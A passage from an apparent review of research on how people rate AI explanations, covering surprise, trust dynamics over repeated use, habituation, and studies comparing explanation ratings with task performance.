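Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected the algorithm's rating. When the rating was too low, so were the bars. For instance, a good final grade might appear as a strong negative. The researchers hoped people would compare the chart with the CV and notice the mistake.

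The charts did not make inaccurate outputs seem more unexpected. People who saw them felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 compared with 2.58 on a 5-point scale), but they also stayed closer to its inaccurate ratings than people without charts did. When the ratings were accurate, the charts made no significant difference to behaviour. This comparison was exploratory, and the study did not ask people to rate the charts. Still, an evaluation based on the understanding score would have judged the charts successful.

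### What people want explained after a surprise

An unexpected output can also change which explanation people prefer. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire et al., 2021) summarises a study by Riveiro and Thill of an AI that classified text. The study compared counterfactual explanations with factual ones, which give the reasons for the output. Factual explanations were appropriate when the output was what people expected, but neither kind seemed appropriate when it wasn't.

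This may be because neither kind explains why the person's own expectation was wrong. Someone who was sure the Tootlemania review was genuine can read a list of reasons for "fake" and still not know what is wrong with their own reasons.

In *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (2023), Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues tested explanations that try to fill this gap. One of their systems predicted whether a nursery would accept a child, put the child on a waiting list or reject the application. A basic explanation followed the steps of the model's decision. The new kind started with the usual pattern, that a child who already has good childcare would normally be much more likely to join the waiting list than to get a priority place. It then gave an exception, that among children of average health whose parents have challenging jobs, those with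 good childcare almost always get priority.

Participants rated the explanations on completeness, whether they helped people understand the AI's reasoning, and whether they made people want to act on the prediction. The new explanations generally did at least as well as the basic ones, and participants valued them most when they had expected an outcome different from the AI's prediction.

The benefit of explanations that address surprise depended on whether participants expected the output, so a study that mostly uses expected outputs will understate that benefit. The new explanations contained more information than the basic ones, so some of their advantage could come from the extra detail. Maruf and colleagues inferred readers' likely expectations from statistics about the data, so an explanation could address an expectation the reader never had.

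### When the questionnaire asks about expectations

Some satisfaction scores include expectations by design. In the fake-review study, Naveed and colleagues asked participants which explanation they were more satisfied with and which had better met their expectations, and each answer made up half of the satisfaction score.

If a questionnaire asks about one explanation at a time, an item about whether it met expectations creates a contrast effect, because raters must compare the explanation with what they expected. A person who expected nonsense can truthfully say that a mediocre explanation met their expectations, while a person who expected a great deal cannot. Two groups that think an explanation is equally good could then give it different satisfaction scores.

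Naveed and colleagues asked people to compare two explanations, which removes part of this problem because a person with high standards applies them to both. Expectations about content can still affect the ratings. The researchers based the justifications on interviews about how people spot fake reviews, so the justifications were more likely than the saliency maps to contain what participants expected to see. Satisfaction averaged 1.33 on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favor the justifications. This was the highest average of the six qualities, barely above understandability at 1.31.

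The item also gives no credit to a map that correctly reveals that the classifier relied on a word nobody expected.

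## How do trust and ratings change as people use a system?

Trust in an AI usually moves closer to matching how well the system performs, if people can see its mistakes. But a long run of early errors can leave knowledgeable users distrustful even after the errors stop. Ratings of explanations may well change in similar ways, but few studies have tracked them. Most studies that follow people over time measure trust or behaviour instead.

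### Four processes behind one score

Suppose someone uses the fake-review detector for an hour and then gives its saliency maps 5 out of 7. After the first few reviews, the same person would have given them 4. At least four things could explain the change:

- *Justified updating:* the person has seen more verdicts and has a better idea of how often the detector is right.
- *A first impression:* the first few verdicts happened to be right, and the person has viewed everything since in that light.
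- *Learning to read the explanations:* the coloured words meant little at first, but the person can now interpret them quickly.
- *Fatigue or habituation:* the person is tired of the maps, or so used to them that they no longer get a proper look.

In the measurement model from the first section, updating and first impressions change perceived accuracy (*A*) and trust (*T*). In a study of clarity, learning can change quality (*Q*) itself, because the map really is clearer to someone with practice. Fatigue changes rating habits (*H*), so they no longer cancel out when the same person rates two methods one after the other.

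A single score at the end mixes all four. Repeated scores can partly separate them, because each process should leave a different pattern.

| Process | Expected pattern in repeated ratings |
|---|---|
| Justified updating | Ratings follow the system's performance |
| First impression | People who saw the same outputs in a different order still disagree at the end |
| Learning to read | Ratings rise most for unfamiliar formats, and the gain carries over to another model explained in the same way |
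| Fatigue or habituation | People answer faster and give good and bad explanations similar scores |

### A simple rule for trust

To recognise a first-impression effect, we need some idea of what trust would do without one. One simple possibility is that each output moves trust a fifth of the way towards the latest outcome:

new trust = old trust + 0.2 × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an error. If trust starts at 0.5, one correct output raises it to 0.6 and a second to 0.68. The table shows how trust changes over ten outputs, half of them correct.

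| | Start | After 5 outputs | After 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct, then five wrong | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Five wrong, then five correct | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

Under this rule the most recent outputs matter most, so the system that started badly ends up with far more trust. Giving recent outputs more weight is sensible if the system might have changed, for instance because of an update. If its accuracy is fixed, all ten outputs are equally informative, and a person who kept a running average would end at 0.5 in either order. Neither the rule nor the running average gives early outputs extra weight.

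### How trust settles

*User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017) measured trust after every output. The 21 participants played quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. A simulated monitor signalled, without explanation, whether each glass was faulty. Participants decided whether to pass the glass, then saw its true condition. They each inspected 30 glasses with each of four monitors, which were 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% accurate.

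Trust in the three imperfect monitors settled after about 20 to 26 glasses, at levels that closely followed the monitors' accuracy. In a later experiment, Yu et al. (2019) again found that trust moved towards the system's accuracy. It rose for systems that were more than 70% accurate and fell for the rest.

Errors changed trust more than correct outputs did. With trust rescaled from 0 to 1, one error in the 2017 experiment lowered it by 0.17 on average, while four correct outputs in a row raised it by only 0.20. This could happen even if people gave errors no extra weight, because high trust has more room to fall than to rise. Under the simple rule, someone whose trust is 0.8 loses 0.16 after an error and gains 0.04 after a correct output. But the rule also implies that each further error lowers trust by less than the one before, so three in a row would lower this person's trust by 0.39.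 Participants' trust actually fell by 0.58 after three errors, and the third lowered it the most, so long runs of errors seem to lower trust more than the rule predicts.

The same error also reduced trust less later on than at the beginning. Yu and colleagues call this the inertia of trust, and advise researchers to wait until trust has settled before measuring it. Many studies of explanations don't wait that long. Chae and colleagues, for example, showed each person four loan applications, and Pafla and colleagues asked eight questions. If trust takes 20 or more outputs to settle in a task as simple as checking glasses, the scores in those studies probably depended a good deal on which cases came up.

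### The insect experiment

The glass inspectors always found out whether the monitor had been right, but people in the insect study mentioned earlier had to judge that for themselves. That study, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020), analysed data from 55 people who had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology and 56 who knew little or nothing about it.

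Each participant reviewed 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a label and a saliency map. An entomologist on the team, not an AI, wrote the labels, 19 correct and 21 wrong, and made the saliency maps by highlighting the parts of each photograph that she would have used to identify the animal. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five photographs, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

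The order in which participants saw correct and wrong labels affected average trust only among the experienced participants. Those who saw the wrong labels first trusted the system less than any other group. Their trust rose slightly once the labels became correct but stayed low. Experienced participants who saw the correct labels first started with high trust and lost much of it when the errors began. Novices trusted the system in either order, and their trust did not change significantly over time.

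At the end, participants estimated how accurate the system had been. Novices overestimated its accuracy in both orders, presumably because they missed many of the mistakes. Experienced participants gave higher estimates if they had seen the correct labels first, even though everyone had seen the same 40 photographs.

Their comments followed a similar pattern. Of the 28 experienced participants who saw correct labels first, 21 wrote that their trust had started high and then fallen. Of the 27 who saw wrong labels first, only eight said their trust had risen, while 11 said they had never trusted the system and five said their trust had fallen. One of them noticed the late improvement but wrote that the earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous".

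At most part of this is strong evidence of a first-impression effect. The table shows trust under the simple rule and under a running average for the same 40 photographs, starting at 0.5 in both cases.

| | Correct first: average of 8 reports | Correct first: final trust | Wrong first: average of 8 reports | Wrong first: final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
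| Running average | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Halfway through the experiment, one group had seen almost only correct labels and the other only errors, so their trust should have differed at that point. Someone whose trust was an unbiased running average of the system's accuracy would report much higher average trust if they saw the correct labels first. The difference in average trust may only show that experienced people noticed the errors.

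The failure to recover is better evidence. After the wrong labels, trust should have climbed to 0.48 with a running average, or to 0.99 under the simple rule, but real participants' trust barely rose. Early or negative events must therefore weigh more than they do in either calculation. Giving errors some extra weight isn't enough to explain the result. If a correct label moved trust only a twentieth of the way towards 1, and an error moved it a fifth of the way towards 0, trust would still end at 0.62 under the simple rule.

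Lasting distrust may not have been a mistake. The system was wrong more than half the time, so someone who thinks a classifier needs to be 90% accurate could reasonably have given it a low score throughout. The accuracy estimates are harder to defend, because participants gave different numbers after seeing the same evidence. The experiment was also extreme, since few people would keep using a real product after 21 errors in a row.

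The experiment also shows that results depend on when researchers ask about trust. Participants filled in a longer trust questionnaire after the last photograph, and the effect of order on their answers fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.055). Researchers who had used only this questionnaire would probably have reported that order made no difference.

For every photograph, participants also rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate the highlighted explanation was for the system's answer. That comes to 4,440 ratings of the same explanations, shown in two different orders. Nourani and colleagues included the question mainly to make people look at the labels and maps, and the paper doesn't report the answers. Those ratings could have shown whether people rate the map for a correct label lower after seeing 21 wrong labels.

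### A single early or late error

Isolated errors seem to do less lasting damage. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after an error, whether early or late, and recovered quickly in both cases. Reliance fell significantly only after an early error, and it also recovered.

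*When Algorithms Err* reports a more persistent effect in two experiments. A substantial early error reduced reliance for a long time, while a late one reduced it less and only temporarily. When people had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions, the timing of the error had no significant effect. Trust and reliance may also differ, since a person can report renewed trust while still checking the advice more often.

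*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) found that errors reduced trust more when they came late. Its 364 participants played either military operators looking for threats or social media moderators protecting children. Each saw 14 images that a classifier had judged. The classifier either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

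Trust averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. It was lowest, at 2.72, when the final image produced a severe false alarm, compared with 3.35 when that false alarm was minor. All the significant differences between individual conditions were in the military scenario. The simple rule also predicts lower trust when the error comes last, but with a much larger gap (0.78, compared with 0.97 when the error comes first, on its scale from 0 to 1).

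The timing of the trust measurements could explain why these results differ. Freel and colleagues asked about trust immediately after the last image, so people who saw a late error had no chance to see the system recover. Kahr and colleagues followed people for longer and found that trust returned. Late errors may lower a final trust score the most, while early errors have a more lasting effect on whether people use the system. In a comparison of two explanation methods, one could therefore lose just because its test happened to end with a mistake.

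### Do first impressions affect the use of explanations?

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first information one receives. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, using a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for particular actions and objects. They analysed data from 110 students, who used the tool to check whether kitchen staff were following nine rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards.

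Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, four involved things it often got wrong, and the remaining one was an attention check. Some students started with the tool's strengths and others with its weaknesses. About half also saw explanations, which showed the video segments behind each answer, the activities the tool had detected and its confidence in each component.

Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, probably because they relied more on watching the videos themselves. But they also underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. Explanations did not significantly change the number of mistakes or correct these underestimates.

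Among the students with explanations, those who started with the weaknesses reported using the explanations less. The 54 students each answered a question about three parts of the explanation. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysis appears to treat the 162 answers as if they came from different people. Answers from one person tend to be similar, so treating them as independent makes a chance difference more likely to look significant.

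The students also rated how helpful the explanations were. Nourani and colleagues write in their discussion that people who saw the strengths first found the explanations significantly more helpful. But their results section reports only that students preferred the video segments to the other two parts in either order, and doesn't report a significant effect of order on helpfulness. Such an effect would be the most direct evidence that a first impression changes explanation ratings, but unfortunately the paper doesn't give the numbers.

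*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes the same experiment, so it should not be counted as a replication. It adds a model of how past experience affects use. In this model, the background people bring to a system influences how they use it, each interaction soon becomes part of their recent experience, and recent experience eventually becomes part of their background. Someone's first impression of a new detector may therefore come partly from their experience with older products.

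### What a final score can miss

In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) asked 15 university students and staff to label segments of an interview transcript with help from a program that learned from their corrections. Only some participants saw explanations, which were based on the words and punctuation in each segment. During the 60- to 90-minute task, participants thought aloud and repeatedly rated, on a 7-point scale, how much they trusted the program to help with the remaining segments.

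Among people who saw explanations, trust rose until the middle of the session and then returned to its starting level, while it declined among those who didn't. In giving their reasons, people with explanations mostly talked about whether the program was getting better, while people without them complained that they couldn't tell how it worked.

The groups did not differ significantly in overall trust, and Holliday and colleagues argue that a single score at the end would have led researchers to wrongly conclude that explanations had no effect. Their general point is right, because trust that rises and then falls by the same amount looks unchanged if researchers measure it only at the start and the end. But the experiment is weak evidence that explanations caused the rise, because it had only 15 participants, and the paper shows the ratings of only four of them and reports no statistical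 test of the two patterns. The program also learned from each person's corrections, so participants may have seen different levels of accuracy.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared ratings before and after use and found that satisfaction improved modestly in one condition. It also suggests that trust may decline without explanations or feedback because people become unsure how to assess the outputs, which fits the complaints in the transcript study. Because it measured ratings only twice, it can't show whether they rose steadily or peaked in between.

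The effect of an explanation may also depend on the model's accuracy. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated jail time for 20 criminal cases with advice from a model that was either accurate or inaccurate. Reported trust rose over the session when the model was accurate. Human-like explanations did not affect trust overall, but they increased it when the model was accurate.

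### Learning to read the explanations

People may need practice before they can learn anything from an unfamiliar explanation. If so, a first rating underestimates how useful the explanation would be to a regular user. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) provides some behavioural evidence for this. It studied models that first detect features people can recognise, called concepts, and then use them to produce an output. Participants could see and correct the detected concepts.

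Experts generally made fewer corrections over successive items. The decline was sharp among those who saw saliency maps as well as concepts. Among those who saw only the concepts, corrections fell at first and then rose, perhaps because these experts were using corrections to find out how the model worked. Lay people also made fewer corrections over time when the model had detected the concepts correctly.

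The decline in corrections seems more likely to reflect people learning which corrections were worth making than fatigue. Fatigue should also have reduced corrections when the model had detected the wrong concepts, but in those cases lay people kept making about two per item throughout. The study measured corrections rather than ratings, and people who have learned to read an explanation might not rate it any higher, since they may also have learned what it leaves out.

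Trust can also change as users learn to spot mistakes. Pareek et al. (2024) point out that better accuracy can restore trust only if users can detect the improvement, and that even then trust often doesn't return to its earlier level. A novice who slowly learns to identify insects could start to trust a classifier less as they notice more of its mistakes, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

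### Fatigue and habituation

Asking for a rating after every output gives researchers more data, but it tires participants. Some of the glass inspectors said 30 rounds with one monitor felt too long, and Yu and colleagues suggest asking after every third output. Participants can also work out what the study is about from repeated questions, as Nourani and colleagues acknowledge.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for habituation among people who review code written by AI agents as part of their real work. Over time, reviewers approved more of the code and wrote 28% fewer comments on it. Reviewers whose approvals rose more also tended to cut their comments more, with a correlation of about −0.56 between the two changes. The paper considers three explanations: reviewers had learned that the code was reliable, they were under pressure from a growing backlog, or they had stopped looking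 carefully.

The paper favours the last one, arguing that people who had learned to trust the code would approve more but keep inspecting it as thoroughly. That seems wrong, because one of the main benefits of trusting something is having to check it less, so a reasonable reviewer would approve more and inspect less. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The paper accepts that some of the reduction may be rational but argues that it is too large to be entirely so. To settle the question, researchers would need to know whether reviewers began to miss more faults.

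If the same thing happens with explanations, people may give stable or even rising scores to explanations they no longer read.

### Beyond one session

Nearly all of these experiments lasted an hour or less. Few, if any, studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to have asked people to rate an AI's explanations repeatedly over several sessions. Sunny lists repeated exposure to explanations as a topic for future work. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people rated a chatbot as a whole.

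Ratings can move in either direction as people use a system. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session, whether or not it was personalised. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that an assistant that tried to build a relationship with the user was initially 11 percentage points more engaging than one that avoided doing so, but this advantage shrank over a month of use as the novelty wore off. The difference in how helpful people found the two assistants did not change significantly over the month.

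An attractive explanation format could lose its advantage in the same way, especially if people are rating their satisfaction. A one-hour study would measure the format only when it is most appealing. It is hard to say how long a study needs to be, but *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) ran for four weeks because earlier research had suggested that was the minimum for detecting changes that don't follow a straight line.

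A longer study creates a new problem, because the system, the tasks and the users can all change between sessions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a way to separate some of these changes. It divides the effect of a decision tool at time *t* into two parts:

*τ*ₜ = *δ*ₜ + Δₜ

Here *τ*ₜ is the tool's effect on people who have been using it, *δ*ₜ is its immediate effect without that earlier exposure, and Δₜ is the part that comes from repeated use. The paper calls Δₜ the habituation effect, which can include learning as well as boredom or carelessness. For example, people may follow the tool as often as before but make better decisions because they have learned when it is likely to be right.

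The method is for studying decisions, but the same comparison would work for ratings. Suppose regular users give a detector's saliency maps an average of 4.8 out of 7 in the first week and 5.4 in the fourth. If newcomers in the fourth week rate the same maps 5.3, repeated use accounts for only about 0.1 of the increase, and most of the rest probably comes from a change in the detector or the reviews. If the newcomers rate them 4.8, repeated use accounts for the whole 0.6, but researchers would still have to find out whether the regular users had learned to read the maps or just got used to them.

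## Do highly rated explanations help people more?

Highly rated explanations don't reliably help people more. In several experiments, people gave equal or higher ratings to explanations that left them no better at the task, or even worse. But many of these studies are too small to rule out a modest link between ratings and performance, and in some of them the people who gave higher ratings did perform better.

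What counts as help depends on the task. An explanation might help someone predict what the model will do, catch its mistakes, or learn to do the job without it. The answer also depends on what researchers compare. They can test whether the method with the higher average rating helps more, which is what a designer choosing between two methods needs to know, or whether people do better on the items where they rated the explanation highly. These tests can give different results. For example, a popular method might be useless on average, even though the few people who understand it perform better and like it more.

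### Predicting the model

*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a model's output on a given input, whether or not that output is right. Hase and Bansal, whose student raters mostly ignored the model's mistakes, also tested whether the explanations helped those students predict the outputs of two models. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

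In *forward simulation*, each student:

1. studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations,
2. predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs,
3. studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations,
4. predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In *counterfactual simulation*, students saw an input and the model's output, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without explanations and then with an explanation of the original output. For instance, the model classified one review as positive even though it began "Pretty much sucks". The edit changed this phrase to "Mostly just bothers". One explanation attributed the original output mostly to the words "funny" and "moment". The edit kept both words, so the output would probably stay positive, and it did.

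Both tests measured help by how much a student's accuracy improved between the two rounds. Hase and Bansal added several controls. The forward test never explained the inputs students were tested on, because many explanations give away the output. Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so students couldn't succeed by giving the answer they believed was correct, which distorts many prediction tasks. Students also had to answer every item, so a method that explained only a few inputs well gained no advantage. But no group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

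The study compared five methods. LIME lists a few important features with a weight for each. Anchor gives a rule under which the output almost always stays the same. The prototype method shows the most similar of the model's stored cases, and the decision boundary method shows edits that would flip the output. The composite combines all four. The table shows average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, of how well each method showed the model's reasons, and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

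| Method | Rating, income data | Change in accuracy | Rating, film reviews | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 5.36 | +11.3 | 4.78 | +1.0 |
| Composite | 5.10 | +0.3 | 4.47 | +3.8 |
| Anchor | 4.99 | +5.0 | 3.86 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | 4.61 | +5.3 | 3.85 | −1.9 |
| Prototype | 4.20 | +1.7 | 4.45 | +3.7 |

Only LIME's improvement on the income data was statistically significant, though prototypes also helped significantly in counterfactual simulation when the two datasets were combined. LIME had the highest rating in both datasets but made almost no difference for film reviews, and the composite had high ratings without a clear benefit in either. Across the five methods, the correlation between ratings and improvements is about 0.5 in each dataset. That is fairly large, but it could easily be chance with only five methods and margins of error of about 9 to 13 points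 on each improvement.

Individual ratings didn't reliably predict success either. In the counterfactual test, students rated an explanation and made a prediction about the same item. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For income data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Hase and Bansal point out that these results don't rule out an association. If the true change were near the top of either range, the chance of a correct prediction would differ by roughly 30 percentage points between the lowest and highest ratings, which would make ratings quite useful.

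One of the study's examples suggests how a reasonable explanation can fail to help. The model had called a review of "a bittersweet film" positive, and Anchor explained this output with a rule whose condition was the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary". The rule applies only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so students couldn't use it to predict that the output would become negative. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 responses to this item were correct. A rater could still fairly say that the rule showed a reason for the original output.

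### Catching the AI's mistakes

Most people use an AI to help them make a decision, not to predict what the AI will say. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both situations with photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained each judgment either by showing four plates it considered similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

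In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the other, people made their own decision, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with both kinds of explanation. Participants rated and compared the AIs rather than the explanations, but the AIs differed only in their explanations.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
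| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making their own decision** | | |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People making their own decisions preferred the ingredient list, and they trusted the AI more and found it more helpful (68% to 32%) when it gave one. But the list made them significantly worse at overruling bad advice. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. This mistake is fairly easy to see when the churros are shown beside four photographs of fries.

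The preference reversed when people had to predict the AI's decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that prediction forces people to study the explanations, so they prefer the kind that takes less effort. People making their own decisions can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. Whatever the reason, a preference measured in one task does not reliably predict preferences in another.

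But the people who preferred the list weren't clearly making a mistake. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, because the AI was right three times out of four:

- Similar plates: 0.75 × 78% + 0.25 × 63% ≈ 74%
- List of ingredients: 0.75 × 81% + 0.25 × 48% ≈ 73%

If these percentages stayed the same with a more accurate AI, people would make better decisions overall with the list once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time. The 3-point advantage behind this calculation could be due to chance. Still, the preference is mainly a problem where missed errors can do serious harm, as in medicine.

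### Explanations with nothing in them

Another way to test ratings is to remove the content of an explanation and see whether its ratings drop. The idea of such a "placebic" explanation comes from a 1970s experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go first at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the researcher gave the empty reason of having to make copies.

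Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The version with a placebic explanation asked for her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", while the version with a real explanation described how it would use them to calculate calories and nutrients.

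| Participants out of ten | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Thought the scope and content of the explanations were just right | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With ten people per group, these results are only suggestive. The placebic text also wasn't completely empty, since it told people that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have believed this claim. The study also had no correct choice of meal, so it can't show whether real explanations helped more.

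Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, did measure performance. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone practised on ten scenarios, saw the correct answers, and then took a test on ten more without help. During practice, one group also received useful explanations, for example that people with a long life expectancy should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group received placebic (uninformative) explanations, for example that claiming at 70 would pay this person the most in the long run.

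In the test, people who had seen useful explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for people who had seen placebic explanations and 2.87 for people who had seen none. The useful explanations were significantly better than the placebic ones. Their advantage over no explanation was not quite significant for errors, but it was significant for the bonuses people earned for accuracy.

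The two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. Shymanski and colleagues counted scores as equivalent if they differed by less than half a point on a 7-point scale, and the result only just passed that test (*p* = .048). The satisfaction score included items on whether people enjoyed the agent and the collaboration, but on items about whether the explanations helped them understand, the useful explanations scored somewhat higher. That difference was not significant, but the researchers couldn't show that the scores were equivalent either.

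In the individual ratings, however, people who made smaller errors in the test rated the explanations as more helpful for understanding (a correlation of −0.32 between rating and error) and rated the practice section higher (−0.39). Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). The first two ratings may not identify the people whom the explanations helped, because participants saw their error and bonus after each test answer, before they filled in the questionnaire. Some probably saw a good score and concluded that the preparation must have been good.

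The age-guessing study *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* used saliency maps that were wrong rather than empty. Its 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs, most with the help of a model's prediction. They rated faithful maps somewhat higher than random ones. Their guesses were off by an average of 8.0 years with faithful maps, 8.7 with random maps, and 8.4 with the prediction alone. The higher-rated maps therefore went with smaller errors, but the differences in error were not significant. One participant thought the AI did a poor job of recognising the face, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Participants who saw no explanation, but were introduced to the model as a fallible teammate called Pat, were also off by 8.0 years on average.

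People aren't always misled by bad explanations. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people judged whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. They tended to go with their own intuition, and fewer followed the AI when its explanations were plausible but unfaithful.

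### Fluent explanations of wrong answers

Flaws in explanations written by language models are harder to spot, because the text reads well even when the answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each participant answered eight questions with help from an AI that was right on four. The AI's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

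Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the AI's response offered a good justification for its answer. The last column averages the two columns before it.

| Answer came with | Rating, AI right | Rating, AI wrong | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.58 | 2.81 | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 5.52 | 5.51 | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
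| Sources | 4.45 | 3.90 | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 5.99 | 5.44 | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Adding an explanation roughly doubled the rating but raised people's overall accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. People rated sources alone lower than explanations alone, yet gave more correct answers when they saw sources. A designer who went by the ratings would choose explanations over sources, and users would make worse decisions.

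Ratings of explanations without sources were almost identical for right and wrong answers (5.52 and 5.51). Explanations of wrong answers scored lower in several of the experiments described earlier, but Kim and colleagues chose questions on which people couldn't easily spot a mistake, which probably explains the difference. With sources, explanations of right answers scored about 0.55 points higher than those of wrong ones, even though people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people followed those less often. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

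Longer explanations can also be more persuasive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct, not to rate its explanation. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and the rest with only a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers that came with longer text.

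Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, while the models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The internal confidence contained information about the models' mistakes that their explanations didn't convey. People's judgements were better when the researchers selected cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may express doubt differently, but the effect of length doesn't seem specific to the older models.

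### Hard exam problems

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of language-model explanation on both ratings and performance. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough mathematics and science to follow an explanation but could seldom check the answer themselves. Each person saw eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

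There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw one addition each: the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a justification written afterwards by a different model, or arguments for and against the answer. The helpfulness column shows how often people thought the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Rated helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly |
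|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Justification | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People judged slightly more answers correctly with traces than with justifications, even though traces got a much lower helpfulness rating. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a 7-point difference, such as 46.9% versus 54.2%, could easily be chance. The main text includes no significance tests for these comparisons.

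Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and justifications significantly increased *false trust* compared with showing the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong. By this measure, the group that saw only answers did worst. Since half of the answers were wrong, false trust can be calculated from the acceptance rates:

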